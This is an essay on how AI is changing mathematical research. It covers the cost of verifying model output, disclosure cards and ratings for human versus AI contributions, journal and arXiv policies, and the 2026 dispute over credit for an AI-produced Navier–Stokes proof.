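Even when a model works without guidance, someone has to check which of its answers are worth keeping. If each check takes *v* hours and a share *p* of the answers is worth keeping, each answer kept requires *v*/*p* hours of checking.

Aletheia's work on the Erdős problems provides a real value for *p*. In December 2025, Feng and colleagues ran Aletheia on 700 problems that Thomas Bloom's database then listed as open. Aletheia's own verifier let through 212 answers, and mathematicians could reach a clear verdict on 200 of them:

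- 137 were fundamentally wrong.
- 50 were correct, but only for a reading of the question that Erdős hadn't intended. Many of these were trivial.
- 13 correctly answered the question he meant to ask.

The success rate was therefore 13 out of the 200 gradable answers that had passed Aletheia's filter, or 6.5 percent. As a share of the 700 problems, it would be less than 2 percent.

Nine of the 13 answers were not new. In five, Aletheia identified a solution that was already in print, and in four it seems to have found independently a solution that already existed. One of those problems was nearly identical to a question from a 2012 selection test for China's school olympiad team. In the remaining four, Aletheia gave the first known answer to all or part of the question, but the experts thought none was enough for a research paper by itself.

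Suppose each check takes two hours, a round number chosen for illustration. If 6.5 percent of the checked answers are useful, finding one takes about 31 hours on average. The table shows how this time changes with the filter and with what people consider useful.

| What people have to check | Answers to check | Useful answers | Hours per useful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer to every problem, with no filter | 700 | 13 | 108 |
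| The gradable answers that Aletheia let through | 200 | 13 | 31 |
| The same answers, if only new results are useful | 200 | 4 | 100 |
| Only the correct ones, after a perfect proof checker | 63 | 13 | 10 |
| What is left after a filter removes 90 percent of the bad answers and no good ones | about 32 | 13 | 5 |

Nobody knows whether Aletheia's verifier threw away anything useful. The first row is based on the assumption that it didn't, in which case the verifier saved people more than two thirds of the work.

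A perfect proof checker would remove the 137 wrong answers but keep the 50 correct answers to the wrong question, so nearly four in five of the remaining answers would still be useless. The hypothetical filter in the last row does better because it also removes most of those 50.

The time spent per useful answer can also be low even when good answers are being lost. If the last filter threw away half of the good answers along with 90 percent of the bad ones, each useful answer would still take only about eight hours. Nobody would notice, because people don't look at what a filter removes. The director has to check a sample of the rejected answers to detect the loss.

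Feng and colleagues checked in two rounds. Mathematicians who mostly weren't specialists in the problems first threw out as many answers as they could, accepting that they might misjudge some, and a few specialists then went through the rest carefully. This lowers the average *v*, because the check that takes less effort comes first. Even so, the first round did not end until twelve days after Aletheia's week-long run.

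These results came from a November 2025 model, and *p* is probably far higher now. As *p* approaches 100 percent, the time spent per useful answer approaches *v*, the time it takes to check one answer. It can't fall any further unless checking gets faster.

### When checking becomes the bottleneck

A mathematician who spends 40 hours a week checking answers can check 20 if each takes two hours. If 6.5 percent of them are useful, she finds an average of 1.3 a week. If the model starts producing answers twice as fast, she still finds 1.3, and the extra answers go unchecked. She will find more only if the answers improve, the filter improves or each check takes less time.

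Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a theory of the whole economy on this imbalance. In their model, the cost of automating a task keeps falling as computing and accumulated knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly, if at all, because it depends on human time, so more and more tasks become cheap to automate but too expensive to check. They argue that companies will then be tempted to use unchecked work, and that having AI check AI creates false confidence when both have the same blind spots. They also suggest that people first adopted AI for chat, images and short pieces of code because they could check these in seconds.

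Mathematics fits this theory only in part, because verifying a proof can take far less work once a computer does the checking, as it did for the Riemann proof. People still have to judge whether a result is new and answers the right question, as they did with the Erdős answers.

The number of papers to check is growing across mathematics. In *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research*, Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026) counted papers on arXiv, the server where mathematicians post their work before publication. Its mathematics section listed 47,127 papers from January to August 2026, 33.5 percent more than a year earlier. Other fields grew too, so Nee and colleagues used them to estimate how many mathematics papers there would have been if the usual relationship between the fields had held. The actual number was 11.9 percent higher, an excess of about 5,000 papers. Checking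 those at two hours each would take about 10,000 hours, or about five working years for one person.

This doesn't prove that AI caused the excess. The timing fits, since the gap opened only in 2026, and more authors now post five or more papers in eight months. Nee and colleagues also ran the same analysis on 14 other fields. Mathematics had the largest break of the 15, but that would happen by chance one time in 15.

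If everything else depends on checking, a good checker becomes more valuable. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) study work in which the quality of each task multiplies the quality of the others. The name comes from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*, even though the rest of the shuttle worked.

Suppose a project's value is the quality of its solving times the quality of its checking. If solving is at 0.5, improving checking from 0.6 to 0.9 raises the value from 0.30 to 0.45. If a model raises solving to 0.95, the same improvement in checking raises the value from 0.57 to about 0.86, almost twice the gain. The model also frees time for checking, so someone who used to divide 40 hours equally between the two tasks can now spend all 40 on checking.

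Gans and Goldfarb conclude that partial automation can raise workers' income, but their argument depends on people still doing at least one task. Once a model checks as well as a person does, that person no longer gains from being the bottleneck. TasteVal suggests that this may already have happened in some parts of experiment design.

Multiplication also makes it risky to measure the human share by counting tasks. Epoch AI has listed more than sixty tasks in AI research and rated each from 0 to 5 by how far current systems automate it. The list helps show where people are still needed, but averaging the ratings would be misleading. If models could do 59 out of 60 tasks but not the last, deciding whether the result is true, the average would be close to the maximum even though every project would still have to wait for a person. Gans and Goldfarb make the same criticism of the indices that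 economists use to predict which jobs AI will replace.

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and Immorlica, 2026) shows that it can make sense to give AI a step that people do better if the step lies in the middle of a chain that AI can run from start to finish. Suppose an agent writes a program, chooses the test cases and writes up the results. A person would choose better test cases, but would have to read the program first and explain the tests to the agent afterwards. If that takes an hour and the better tests save only half an hour, it is faster to let the agent choose them. Demirer and colleagues also find that AI is more likely to carry out a step when it carries out the neighbouring ones. Even a complete list of who did what could therefore include steps that the agent did only because interrupting it would have taken too long.

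## Recording what the human and the model did

Gao (2026) discloses in a one-sentence footnote to *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* that the main idea and framework are the author's and that Claude Fable 5 assisted with the proofs and the writing. Most papers disclose less, but "assisted" could mean anything from tidying up one lemma to proving every theorem. To judge the human's contribution, an outsider needs to know what the person asked for, what the model returned and what the person did with it.

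### Interaction cards

Feng and colleagues propose a *human-AI interaction card*, a short table that lists the main steps in order. Each row describes something a person or a model did, and a link at the bottom leads to the raw prompts and outputs.

The card for the paper on constants in arithmetic geometry records three exchanges. In each, a person asked about a different family of groups and Aletheia returned a correct solution. The card for the paper on gas molecules records a more varied exchange. Deep Think solved an opening problem, the mathematicians asked about a harder version, Aletheia outlined a proof, and the mathematicians worked out the details.

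Another card concerns Erdős problem 1051, on whether certain rapidly converging sums are irrational. After Aletheia solved it, the mathematicians proved a more general version and asked Deep Think for a "meaningful, interesting generalization". Deep Think proposed one without a rigorous proof, and the mathematicians then extended it further and proved it.

The cards make the work look tidier than it was. When Feng and colleagues tried to repeat the project on problem 1051 with Deep Think alone, they found the original interaction too messy to reproduce exactly. The gas molecule card also leaves out the other models that got the same prompt and returned nothing the mathematicians could use, so a reader can't tell that Aletheia's outline was the best of several attempts.

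The raw record is therefore an important part of the card. Feng and colleagues suggest, as a possible minimum, that whenever AI's contribution was essential, researchers should publish the most important prompts and the outputs that contain the new ideas.

### Rating autonomy and significance

Feng and colleagues also rate each result with a letter and a number. The letter describes the AI's autonomy: H for primarily human work, C for essential contributions from both human and AI, and A for results whose core mathematics came from AI. The number describes mathematical significance, from 0 for a student exercise, through 2 for an ordinary research paper, to 4 for a landmark such as the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

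They rate the solution to Erdős problem 1051 A1, because Aletheia found it alone and it was too slight for a research paper. They rate the generalization C2. A paper on volumes in arithmetic geometry is rated H2. Its authors replaced some of their own proofs with an AI-generated argument they preferred, but this was a minor part of the paper.

Separate ratings help clarify headlines such as "AI solves decades-old problem", which could describe either a major advance or an exercise nobody had bothered to do. Several of Aletheia's Erdős solutions are rated only A0. No result in the paper is rated above 2, whereas a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would presumably be C4.

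The letters are harder to assign. If talking to a model leads a mathematician to the key idea, but the model contributes no mathematics, Feng and colleagues rate the result H, even if the research might not have happened without the model. The model's share of the same result could be very large if it were measured by marginal contribution.

### Four stages instead of one label

A result can be rated A even though a person posed the question. Tian and Narayanan (2026) rate the question separately in *From Formulation to Articulation*. They study information theory, the mathematics of storing and transmitting data, and divide research into four stages: formulation, solution, verification and articulation. Verification has two scales, one for reasoning and one for computation.

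| Stage | Codes |
|---|---|
| Formulation | F-0: people supplied the question; F-1: AI changed it substantially; F-2: AI identified it and explained why it mattered |
| Solution | S-0: direct prompting; S-1: a long exchange between person and model; S-2: a harness or team of agents |
| Verification: reasoning | A-0: nobody has checked all of it; A-1: the authors or their collaborators have; A-2: an independent expert has; A-3: a proof assistant such as Lean has |
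| Verification: computation | N-0: the proof doesn't depend on any; N-1: ordinary numerical evidence; N-2: a rigorous certificate; N-3: a certificate that others have reproduced or a computer has formally verified |
| Articulation | T-0: AI wrote the final text; T-1: the authors revised an AI draft; T-2: people led the writing |

(The A here stands for analytical reasoning, not autonomy.)

Tian and Narayanan applied the codes to 24 results, and in every case people had formulated the question. But they relied on public accounts, and note that authors may be unwilling to disclose that a question came from AI.

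A person can also formulate a question without selecting it. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (Acuaviva and Acuaviva, 2026) describes an automated system that searched the literature on Banach space theory, a branch of analysis, for open problems that mathematicians had posed. The system chose which ones to attempt and tried to solve them.

Tian and Narayanan argue against giving a whole paper one label. One of their examples is a paper on the Courtade–Kumar conjecture, a proposed limit on how much a single yes-or-no summary of some data can reveal about a noisy copy of it. AI systems produced the proof of the main theorem under the general direction of the paper's researchers, so "proved with AI assistance" would be too weak a label for it. For an extension to longer summaries, the researchers chose the constructions and interpreted the evidence themselves, so "proved by AI" would be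 misleading there.

They also reject percentages, because time spent, length of text and originality would each give a different figure. A two-line lemma may remove the main obstacle to a theorem, and a model may be able to prove that lemma only because a person first simplified the problem.

Separate codes also make weak points easier to see. One paper calculates the capacity of a channel that randomly deletes bits, to within a hundredth of a bit. Rigorous certificates support its numbers (N-2), but its author wrote that he didn't fully understand the proof connecting those numbers to the capacity. Tian and Narayanan therefore infer A-0 for the reasoning and treat the whole result as provisional.

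Many disclosures were too vague to code. Eleven of the 24 results have no solution code, and nine have no code for who checked the reasoning. Tian and Narayanan's own disclosure lists the tasks AI helped with, including proposing classifications and drafting text, but doesn't name the AI systems.

### A sample card

Suppose a mathematician marks *n* points on a circle and joins every pair with a straight line. She wants to know the largest number of regions into which the lines can divide the disc. The project is invented and the answer is well known, but her card might look like this:

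| Who | What they did |
|---|---|
| Human | Asked for a formula that works for every *n*, with a proof |
| Agent | Counted 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions for one to five points and proposed that the number always doubles |
| Human | Drew six points, counted 31 regions instead of 32, and sent the agent the drawing |
| Agent | Dropped the proposal and proved that the number is 1, plus the number of pairs of points, plus the number of groups of four points |
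| Human | Checked every step of the proof, tested the formula on all six cases and wrote the explanation |
| *Unused attempts* | Two runs with another model, which also proposed doubling |
| *Ratings* | C0; F-0, S-1, A-1, N-0, T-2 |
| *Raw record* | A link to all prompts and outputs, with the name and version of each model |

For six points, the formula gives 1 + 15 + 15 = 31. The C is debatable, because the agent might have found its mistake without her drawing. A reader who prefers an A can look at the raw record and decide. If she had written only that "an AI model assisted with the proof", readers wouldn't know that the agent wrote the whole proof or that she had refuted its first answer.

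The paper itself should also include a short statement of who did what. The acknowledgements in Schwartz's physics paper are a good example. He names the model, its version and the tool he ran it in, lists the tasks it performed, and says that he directed the project and validated the calculations. He also says he is "fully responsible for the scientific content and integrity" of the work. However, the statement should also have credited GPT.

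### Unreadable and missing records

A project can be hard to judge even when everything is published. Reading everything Claude wrote during Schwartz's project, for example, would take roughly eleven working weeks. Tian and Narayanan recommend a complete record that machines can search, together with a shorter account for people. Keeping the two consistent is difficult. One solution would be to link each row of a card to the passage it summarizes, so that a reader can check that row without reading the rest.

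Acuaviva and Acuaviva do something similar in prose. Their paper contains proofs of five results that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro found, and the original outputs are on the project's website. They report that the output for four of the results was essentially correct and mostly needed better writing, apart from small errors and a few misattributed or imprecise citations. For the fifth, whose finished proof takes about 50 pages, the output had the right overall structure but only sketched some parts, so they had to reorganize it and fill in the missing arguments. A reader learns much more from this breakdown than from a single statement about all five.

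Sometimes the record isn't public. In July 2026, Levent Alpöge posted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture on X. The conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to move every point in space to a new position. It says that if such a map stretches or shrinks volumes by the same nonzero factor everywhere, another polynomial map can undo it. Alpöge's map meets this condition, but it sends (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to the same point, so no map can undo it. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, he thanked the mathematician Akhil Mathew for suggesting the problem and Claude Fable 5 for working on it during the World Cup final.

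Other mathematicians quickly confirmed the counterexample, but the post didn't explain how Alpöge and Claude had found it. SonOfLilit writes in *How to Get a Fable CoT for the Jacobian Conjecture Refutation* that many people asked for the reasoning trace, but none appeared. SonOfLilit tried to reconstruct one by giving Claude the answer, having it write directions that didn't reveal the result, and having a second copy of Claude follow them. In September, van den Essen (2026) wrote in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* that it was "not at all clear" how Alpöge had found the example. Van den Essen, who had worked on the conjecture since 1985, then showed how someone could find a counterexample with elementary mathematics and no AI.

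These reconstructions show how someone could have found a counterexample, but they don't show how Alpöge and Claude found theirs. Gao credits David Speyer with a geometric explanation of why the map worked within days of the announcement, but mathematicians still couldn't tell whether Alpöge had typed one sentence or guided the model step by step.

Most researchers can't publish a full trace, because AI companies usually hide it from them. They can still publish their prompts and the model's answers. The prompts matter most for judging what the human contributed, because they contain nearly everything the person told the model.

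Without a log, authors have to rely on memory, and they tend to overestimate their own share of the work. In 1979, the psychologists Michael Ross and Fiore Sicoly asked married couples how much each spouse contributed to various household tasks, and the two estimates usually added up to more than 100 percent. A human co-author can object to a one-sided account, but the model may never be shown the draft. The mathematician with the circle might later remember suspecting that the doubling would fail, when she had drawn the sixth point only to illustrate her paper. It is safer to fill in the card during the project, with the log open.

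### Incentives to hide or exaggerate

Acuaviva and Acuaviva warn that if mathematicians automatically value a theorem less because AI helped to prove it, only authors who disclose the help will lose credit. They worry most about early-career researchers, for whom a few results can decide a job or a grant. Researchers might also keep their best ideas away from AI because they fear "losing" the result if the model makes the decisive contribution.

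A rough calculation shows how strong the incentive to hide AI use could be. Suppose an author who discloses it loses 30 percent of the credit for a paper, and an author who hides it has a 2 percent chance of getting caught. Disclosure would then be the better choice only if the penalty for getting caught were more than 15 times what the paper is worth to the author.

Acuaviva and Acuaviva propose judging a theorem on its mathematical merits, however its authors found it, while still requiring them to be open about the process. This makes sense for a journal deciding whether to publish the theorem, but it is less convincing for a university deciding whom to hire, because it wants to know what the candidate can do.

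*When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) suggests that disclosing only that a researcher used AI can make readers think less of the researcher before they learn how the researcher checked the output. Authors therefore have a self-interested reason to describe their checks in the disclosure.

Feng and colleagues point out that some mathematicians can get more attention by overstating what AI contributed to their work, and that AI's promoters have obvious reasons to do the same. Publishing the prompts makes exaggeration by either group easier to detect.

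### Disclosure rules and compliance

arXiv requires authors to report significant use of generative AI, in line with the standards of their subject, and holds them responsible for everything in the paper. It doesn't accept AI systems as authors. In 2026 it also introduced a one-year suspension for authors who submit unchecked AI output. CERN Courier (2026) reports that this requires "incontrovertible evidence", such as references to papers that don't exist or a model's leftover instructions to fill in the real numbers.

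The suspension punishes carelessness more than secrecy, so an author who hides a model's role but checks every reference is unlikely to be suspended. Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026). The volume of papers makes enforcement harder. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports 40,363 submissions in September 2026, almost twice as many as two years earlier. In October, arXiv began limiting authors to two new submissions a month.

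*Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) found disclosure policies at 35 of 65 computer science conferences. Most of these policies are closely based on the rules of four large societies, AAAI, ACL, ACM and IEEE. ACL and ACM explain when authors have to disclose AI use, while AAAI and IEEE ask for disclosure of any use and give little further guidance. None of the four specifies what details to include, so a footnote as short as Gao's could satisfy them.

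In 2023, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors and the Committee on Publication Ethics told researchers to declare their use of AI, and large publishers including Springer Nature, Elsevier and Wiley updated their instructions. *Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge* (He and Bu, 2025) examined the policies of 5,114 journals and searched the full text of a large collection of papers for disclosures of AI use. About 70 percent of the journals had a policy on AI, but only about 0.1 percent of the papers published since 2023 disclosed any use. Statistical signs in the text suggested that far more authors had used AI.

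*What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026) found higher rates in engineering, where 1.1 percent of articles disclosed AI use in their text in 2024 and 3.7 percent in 2025. Most of these disclosures were in Elsevier's journals, which ask authors for a separate declaration. He and Bu's collection was mostly open-access papers, so it probably contained fewer articles from those journals. Asking authors directly therefore seems to work better than relying on a general policy, but 3.7 percent is still a lower bound on the share of articles written with AI.

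## Deciding who deserves the credit

Even with a complete record of who did what, people can disagree about who deserves the credit. They usually claim it on one or more of five grounds:

- *Idea:* they thought of the question or of a way to answer it.
- *Work:* they did the calculations or wrote the proof.
- *Necessity:* there would have been no result without them.
- *Priority:* they got there first.
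- *Responsibility:* they answer for the result if it turns out to be wrong.

A mathematician who proves a theorem alone can normally claim all five grounds for credit, so nobody has to ask which one earns it. In research with AI, a model may do all the work without being accountable for any of it, and the person who is accountable may have had no ideas. In a September 2026 dispute over the Navier–Stokes problem, the grounds were divided among at least four parties.

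### The idea behind the proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars, is to determine whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can *blow up*, meaning that its speed somewhere grows without limit in a finite time. The official statement has four versions. Two require a proof that this never happens, and two require an example in which it does. In the examples, a smooth outside force may push the fluid.

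Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the successful approach to Diego Córdoba in Madrid and his former doctoral student Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Most specialists were using computer simulations to look for blowup. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa worked without computers and combined infinitely many layers of well-behaved flow into a flow that blows up. By 2023, they had done this for a version of the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction, but the force they needed was not smooth.

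Infinitely many smooth waves can add up to something rough. Suppose each wave is half as high as the one before but has four times as many crests. The total never rises above twice the height of the first wave, but each wave is twice as steep as the last, so the sum has no definite slope anywhere. The remaining problem was to keep the blowup while making the force smooth.

Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, worked on this with Levent Alpöge for about a year. Alpöge works at Anthropic, but the collaboration was private. They used Claude and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026) dates their main results, blowup with a smooth force for the Euler equations and the related Boussinesq equations, to 15 August. A week later, they had a proof that Lean accepted. Buckmaster called the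 first AI-written proof "the most horrendous I have ever read", and the two began rewriting it to make it readable.

### OpenAI's run

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the company's account of what happened next. On 1 September, its researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium Prize Problems. They decided to try a new internal model on all the open ones, and gave separate groups of agents different versions of the Navier–Stokes problem. They also set some easier problems, and on one of these, nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to prove that solutions of the Euler equations can blow up with no outside force.

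The researchers then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. They used Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group and share them with the others. On 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started, a group of roughly 10,000 agents found a proof of blowup with a smooth force. GPT‑6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalize the proof and verify it in Lean.

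The agents wrote about 300 billion tokens across all the problems, 130 billion of them on Navier–Stokes. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck told Quanta that he estimated the computing cost at several million dollars.

Buckmaster wrote to a mathematician at OpenAI on 3 September, after hearing that news of his progress had reached the company. He spoke to Bubeck on 6 September, and the conversation went badly. Just before midnight on 7 September, Buckmaster published his and Alpöge's results. He apologized for the writing and described one of the papers as "AI slop". OpenAI announced its own proof about twelve hours later.

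There was little disagreement about who solved what first. OpenAI recognizes that Buckmaster and Alpöge were first to solve the Euler problem with a smooth force. Buckmaster and Alpöge don't claim to have solved the Millennium problem, though they say they have an unverified proof of a somewhat easier version.

### What each side says

The bitter part of the dispute is about private conversations and what OpenAI knew. TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* gives both sides' accounts of the conversations and notes that no independent process has tested either account. Scientific American reports that Buckmaster also alleges OpenAI concentrated on outside forces only after learning of his work.

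| Issue | Buckmaster alleges | OpenAI or Bubeck replies | Not in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpöge's authorship | Bubeck twice said he wanted Alpöge removed | Bubeck never asked to remove him from his own work, but didn't want an Anthropic employee as an author of OpenAI's proof | Bubeck said it would be simpler if Alpöge didn't work for Anthropic |
| Buckmaster's career | Bubeck threatened it when Buckmaster said he would go public | It was an "extremely poor choice of words", which Bubeck says he took back at once | Bubeck made the remark and has apologized |
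| Human input | Bubeck's claim of "very little human input" was untrue | The team had no research-level expertise in fluid dynamics | Staff moved agents between problems and passed ideas between groups |
| Choice of approach | OpenAI turned to outside forces after hearing about the pair's work | Agents had every version of the problem, and nobody saw the pair's work before its release | A rumour about the pair prompted OpenAI's effort |
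| Drafts in Codex | He asked whether the model had trained on them and got no answer | Nobody accessed the pair's data to solve the problem | OpenAI's first statement did not rule out an indirect effect through training |

The two accounts of the authorship discussion may be compatible. OpenAI had suggested that Buckmaster write up its Navier–Stokes proof. If Bubeck's remarks concerned only that paper, Buckmaster could be right that Bubeck wanted Alpöge left out, and Bubeck could be right that he never tried to take away credit for the Euler work. The suggestion was still odd, because neither man had produced OpenAI's proof and they had done the related work together. None of the five grounds favours Buckmaster over Alpöge, and the only relevant difference between them was their employer.

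Bubeck and Buckmaster may also mean different things by human input. OpenAI says its staff steered the run a good deal, but they may have contributed almost no mathematics.

The dates don't show whether news of the pair's approach influenced OpenAI. The first agents must have started on 1 or 2 September, before Buckmaster wrote. But if the Euler group started then too, it finished on 3 or 4 September. In that case, OpenAI moved its other agents to Navier–Stokes at about the time of his message or later. OpenAI attributes the move to its own success with Euler, which is plausible. Timestamped logs could show when the agents working with an outside force became the priority, and why.

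A similar method is weak evidence of copying. Howlett reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof follows a method similar to Buckmaster and Alpöge's, although Bubeck says OpenAI's Euler proof is completely different. Both teams could have started from the same published papers. OpenAI's agents had access to a stored copy of the internet, and the European Mathematical Society (2026) notes that the company's paper cites work by Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng.

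OpenAI's statements about the Codex drafts became firmer within a day. On 8 September, the company said it was unlikely that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. The next day, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*, OpenAI told the *New York Times* that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the system in any way. That period includes the August breakthrough but not most of the year before it. A draft from the spring could have contained the general approach, though not the finished proof.

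The answer for the earlier drafts depends partly on the kind of account the pair used. Mills (2026) explains in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* that OpenAI doesn't train on enterprise customers' data by default, but people with personal ChatGPT accounts have to opt out. The Pioneer reported that, as of 12 September, OpenAI had not published its full agent logs or the materials behind its investigation of the prompts.

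The quarrel soon spread beyond the people involved. On 10 September, OpenAI withdrew its sponsorship of a mathematics event at Caltech after researchers criticized the company. In October, Terence Tao reposted a call to stop working with OpenAI, as the Chinese news site 金融界 reported.

### The Fields medallists' declaration

On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, published a declaration that the goals of AI companies and mathematicians are "severely misaligned". A week later, it had more than 7,000 signatures, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Tao was among the first to sign. He had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video a few months earlier, according to Howlett's *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*.

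The medallists argue that solving problems is only a means to understanding, and that mass-produced answers could damage the field. They also complain that companies announce solutions too quickly to write them up properly, isolate the new ideas and cite earlier work. The people who had the ideas may get no credit if nobody takes the time to find out who they were.

Some mathematicians, like the companies, are in a hurry. Buckmaster and Alpöge published papers they weren't happy with because they feared that OpenAI would announce first. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) regrets that the medallists had no time for wider consultation. Pachter (2026) finds this ironic in *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*. Pachter agrees with the medallists' criticism of the companies but thinks that mathematicians have also neglected students and ideas.

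Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, refused to sign. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, agrees that mathematics is in crisis but objects to ranking understanding above solving problems. Some mathematicians mainly want to understand and solve problems to get there, while others, including Gowers, are closer to the opposite. (He discloses that OpenAI gives him free access to some of its models but has never paid him.)

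The disagreement affects how much credit a solution deserves by itself. OpenAI's proof is worth little until someone explains it if understanding is the only goal, but those who found it deserve credit immediately if solving a famous problem is also valuable. Either way, the person who explains the proof deserves some credit too. Sanderson (2026) proposes in *If math is more than proof* that new and compelling "motivated explanations" receive academic credit similar to what mathematicians have traditionally received for proving open problems.

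### Whether an AI system can be an author

OpenAI named itself as the author of its Navier–Stokes paper, while Anthropic named Claude as the author of its paper on zeta zeros. arXiv doesn't accept AI systems as authors, and neither do journals that follow the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors or the Committee on Publication Ethics. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) likewise reserves credit and responsibility for people.

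The usual argument against listing an AI system as an author is that it can't take responsibility for the work. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors sets four conditions for authorship: authors must contribute substantially, help write or critically revise the paper, approve the final version, and agree to be accountable for the work. A model can meet the first two. It could also generate a statement approving the paper and accepting accountability, but the committee doesn't consider that enough, because nobody could hold the model to it.

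Schwartz, who had Claude do his physics calculation and write the paper, objects that students are listed as authors on papers they can't fully answer for. The same is true of many senior scientists. A 2015 paper on the mass of the Higgs boson has 5,154 authors, and surely none of them could defend every part of it.

One reply is that an author can be accountable without knowing everything. The medical editors ask authors to make sure someone investigates and resolves any questions about the work. A student can do that by going back to her notebook, admitting she isn't sure about one section, and asking her supervisor.

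But a model can do much of this too. Claude, for example, corrected a wrong credit in the draft of the zeta paper. A current model could probably answer more questions about a long proof than a second-year student could. The important difference is that the student has something to lose. She may be expelled if she invents a result, which gives readers some reason to trust her. An AI company may withdraw a model after a few months whether the model's papers were right or wrong.

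The rule is harder to apply to scientists who die before a paper appears. Journals often still list them as authors, although they can't approve the final version or answer questions, and a living co-author vouches for their part. If that is acceptable, the responsibility argument shows only that every paper needs an accountable person, not that every author has to be one. Claude could then have been Schwartz's co-author, with Schwartz answering for both. Similarly, the mathematician Doron Zeilberger has for decades listed his computer as a co-author under the name Shalosh B. Ekhad.

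The better reasons to keep AI systems off the author list are practical. Readers use the list to find someone to ask about the paper, and universities use it to decide whom to hire or promote, but a model's name helps with neither. Listing a model could also let its human co-authors blame it for a mistake they should have caught. If a model proved the main theorem, the paper can record that in a statement of contributions, which creates neither problem.

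A company is a more plausible author than a model, because it can correct its papers and face consequences for its mistakes. OpenAI took responsibility for errors in October by withdrawing three manuscripts. But readers also need to know who directed the run and who checked the result, and a company's name doesn't identify those people.

### A theorem from "keep going"

Suppose someone who knows no mathematics picks a famous open problem from a list and gives it to a model. She types "keep going" forty times, and the model produces a new theorem that Lean accepts. (The run on zeta zeros came close to this, although a few of the messages did more than encourage.)

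She has almost no claim to credit for ideas or work, because someone else posed the problem and typing the messages took a few minutes. She can take formal responsibility for the paper, and checking the proof in Lean has already ruled out most possible errors in it. But she can't judge whether the theorem is new or whose methods it uses, so she would need an expert's help before she could answer for the paper.

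In deciding credit, it matters how hard a contribution would have been to replace, as well as whether the result depended on it. The model would have stopped without her messages, which seems to favour giving her credit, but a timer could have sent them. OpenAI says that a rumour prompted its run, so whoever spread the rumour may have been necessary to the Navier–Stokes proof, but nobody would make that person an author.

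Her best claim to credit is priority, because nobody had the theorem before her. The search for large primes offers a precedent. In December 2017, a computer belonging to Jonathan Pace, a volunteer in Tennessee, found the largest prime then known, 2^77,232,917 − 1. Pace hadn't invented the method or written the program. The official credit lists him first, then the author of the software and two people behind the central server, and ends with "et al." for the thousands of volunteers whose computers had tested other numbers.

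Pace got credit for finding the prime, though nobody considered him a great number theorist. The person who typed "keep going" could get the same kind of credit for running the search, with the model named as the source of the proof. She shouldn't get a professorship for it, but she would deserve further credit if she later learned the proof well enough to teach it.

### Earlier authors, builders and funders

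Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa have the strongest claim to the idea behind the Navier–Stokes proof. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, told Quanta that they were the heroes of the story. Buckmaster thinks Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal. But neither man finished the proof, and they would get a few citations under a system that mostly rewards priority. Martínez-Zoroa told Quanta that it "would have been nice to do this ourselves".

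An ordinary citation doesn't show how much a paper owes to its source. A source that supplied the whole strategy gets the same kind of bracketed number as one that supplied a minor lemma. Authors can easily fix this by naming the strategy's inventors in the abstract and explaining what was left to do.

Crediting the papers that a model learned from in training is much harder. A proof may combine methods from many of them without any sign of where each came from. The Leiden Declaration asks authors to trace their sources and also says that nobody should train models on mathematicians' work without their consent. The two demands complement each other. An author whose paper supplied the key idea deserves credit for the theorem, but if a million papers each made the model slightly better, their authors have a stronger case for being asked for permission, and perhaps paid, than for a share of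 the credit.

There would be no proof without a great deal of work by the people who build models. Physicists who build a particle detector are usually listed as authors on the papers that use its data, because they designed it for those experiments. The developers of a commercial algebra program aren't listed on the papers of everyone who uses it. By the same reasoning, someone who builds a harness to attack one problem has a better claim to authorship than someone who helped train a general model. OpenAI built the model, chose the problem and directed the run, so a statement of contributions would have to separate these roles.

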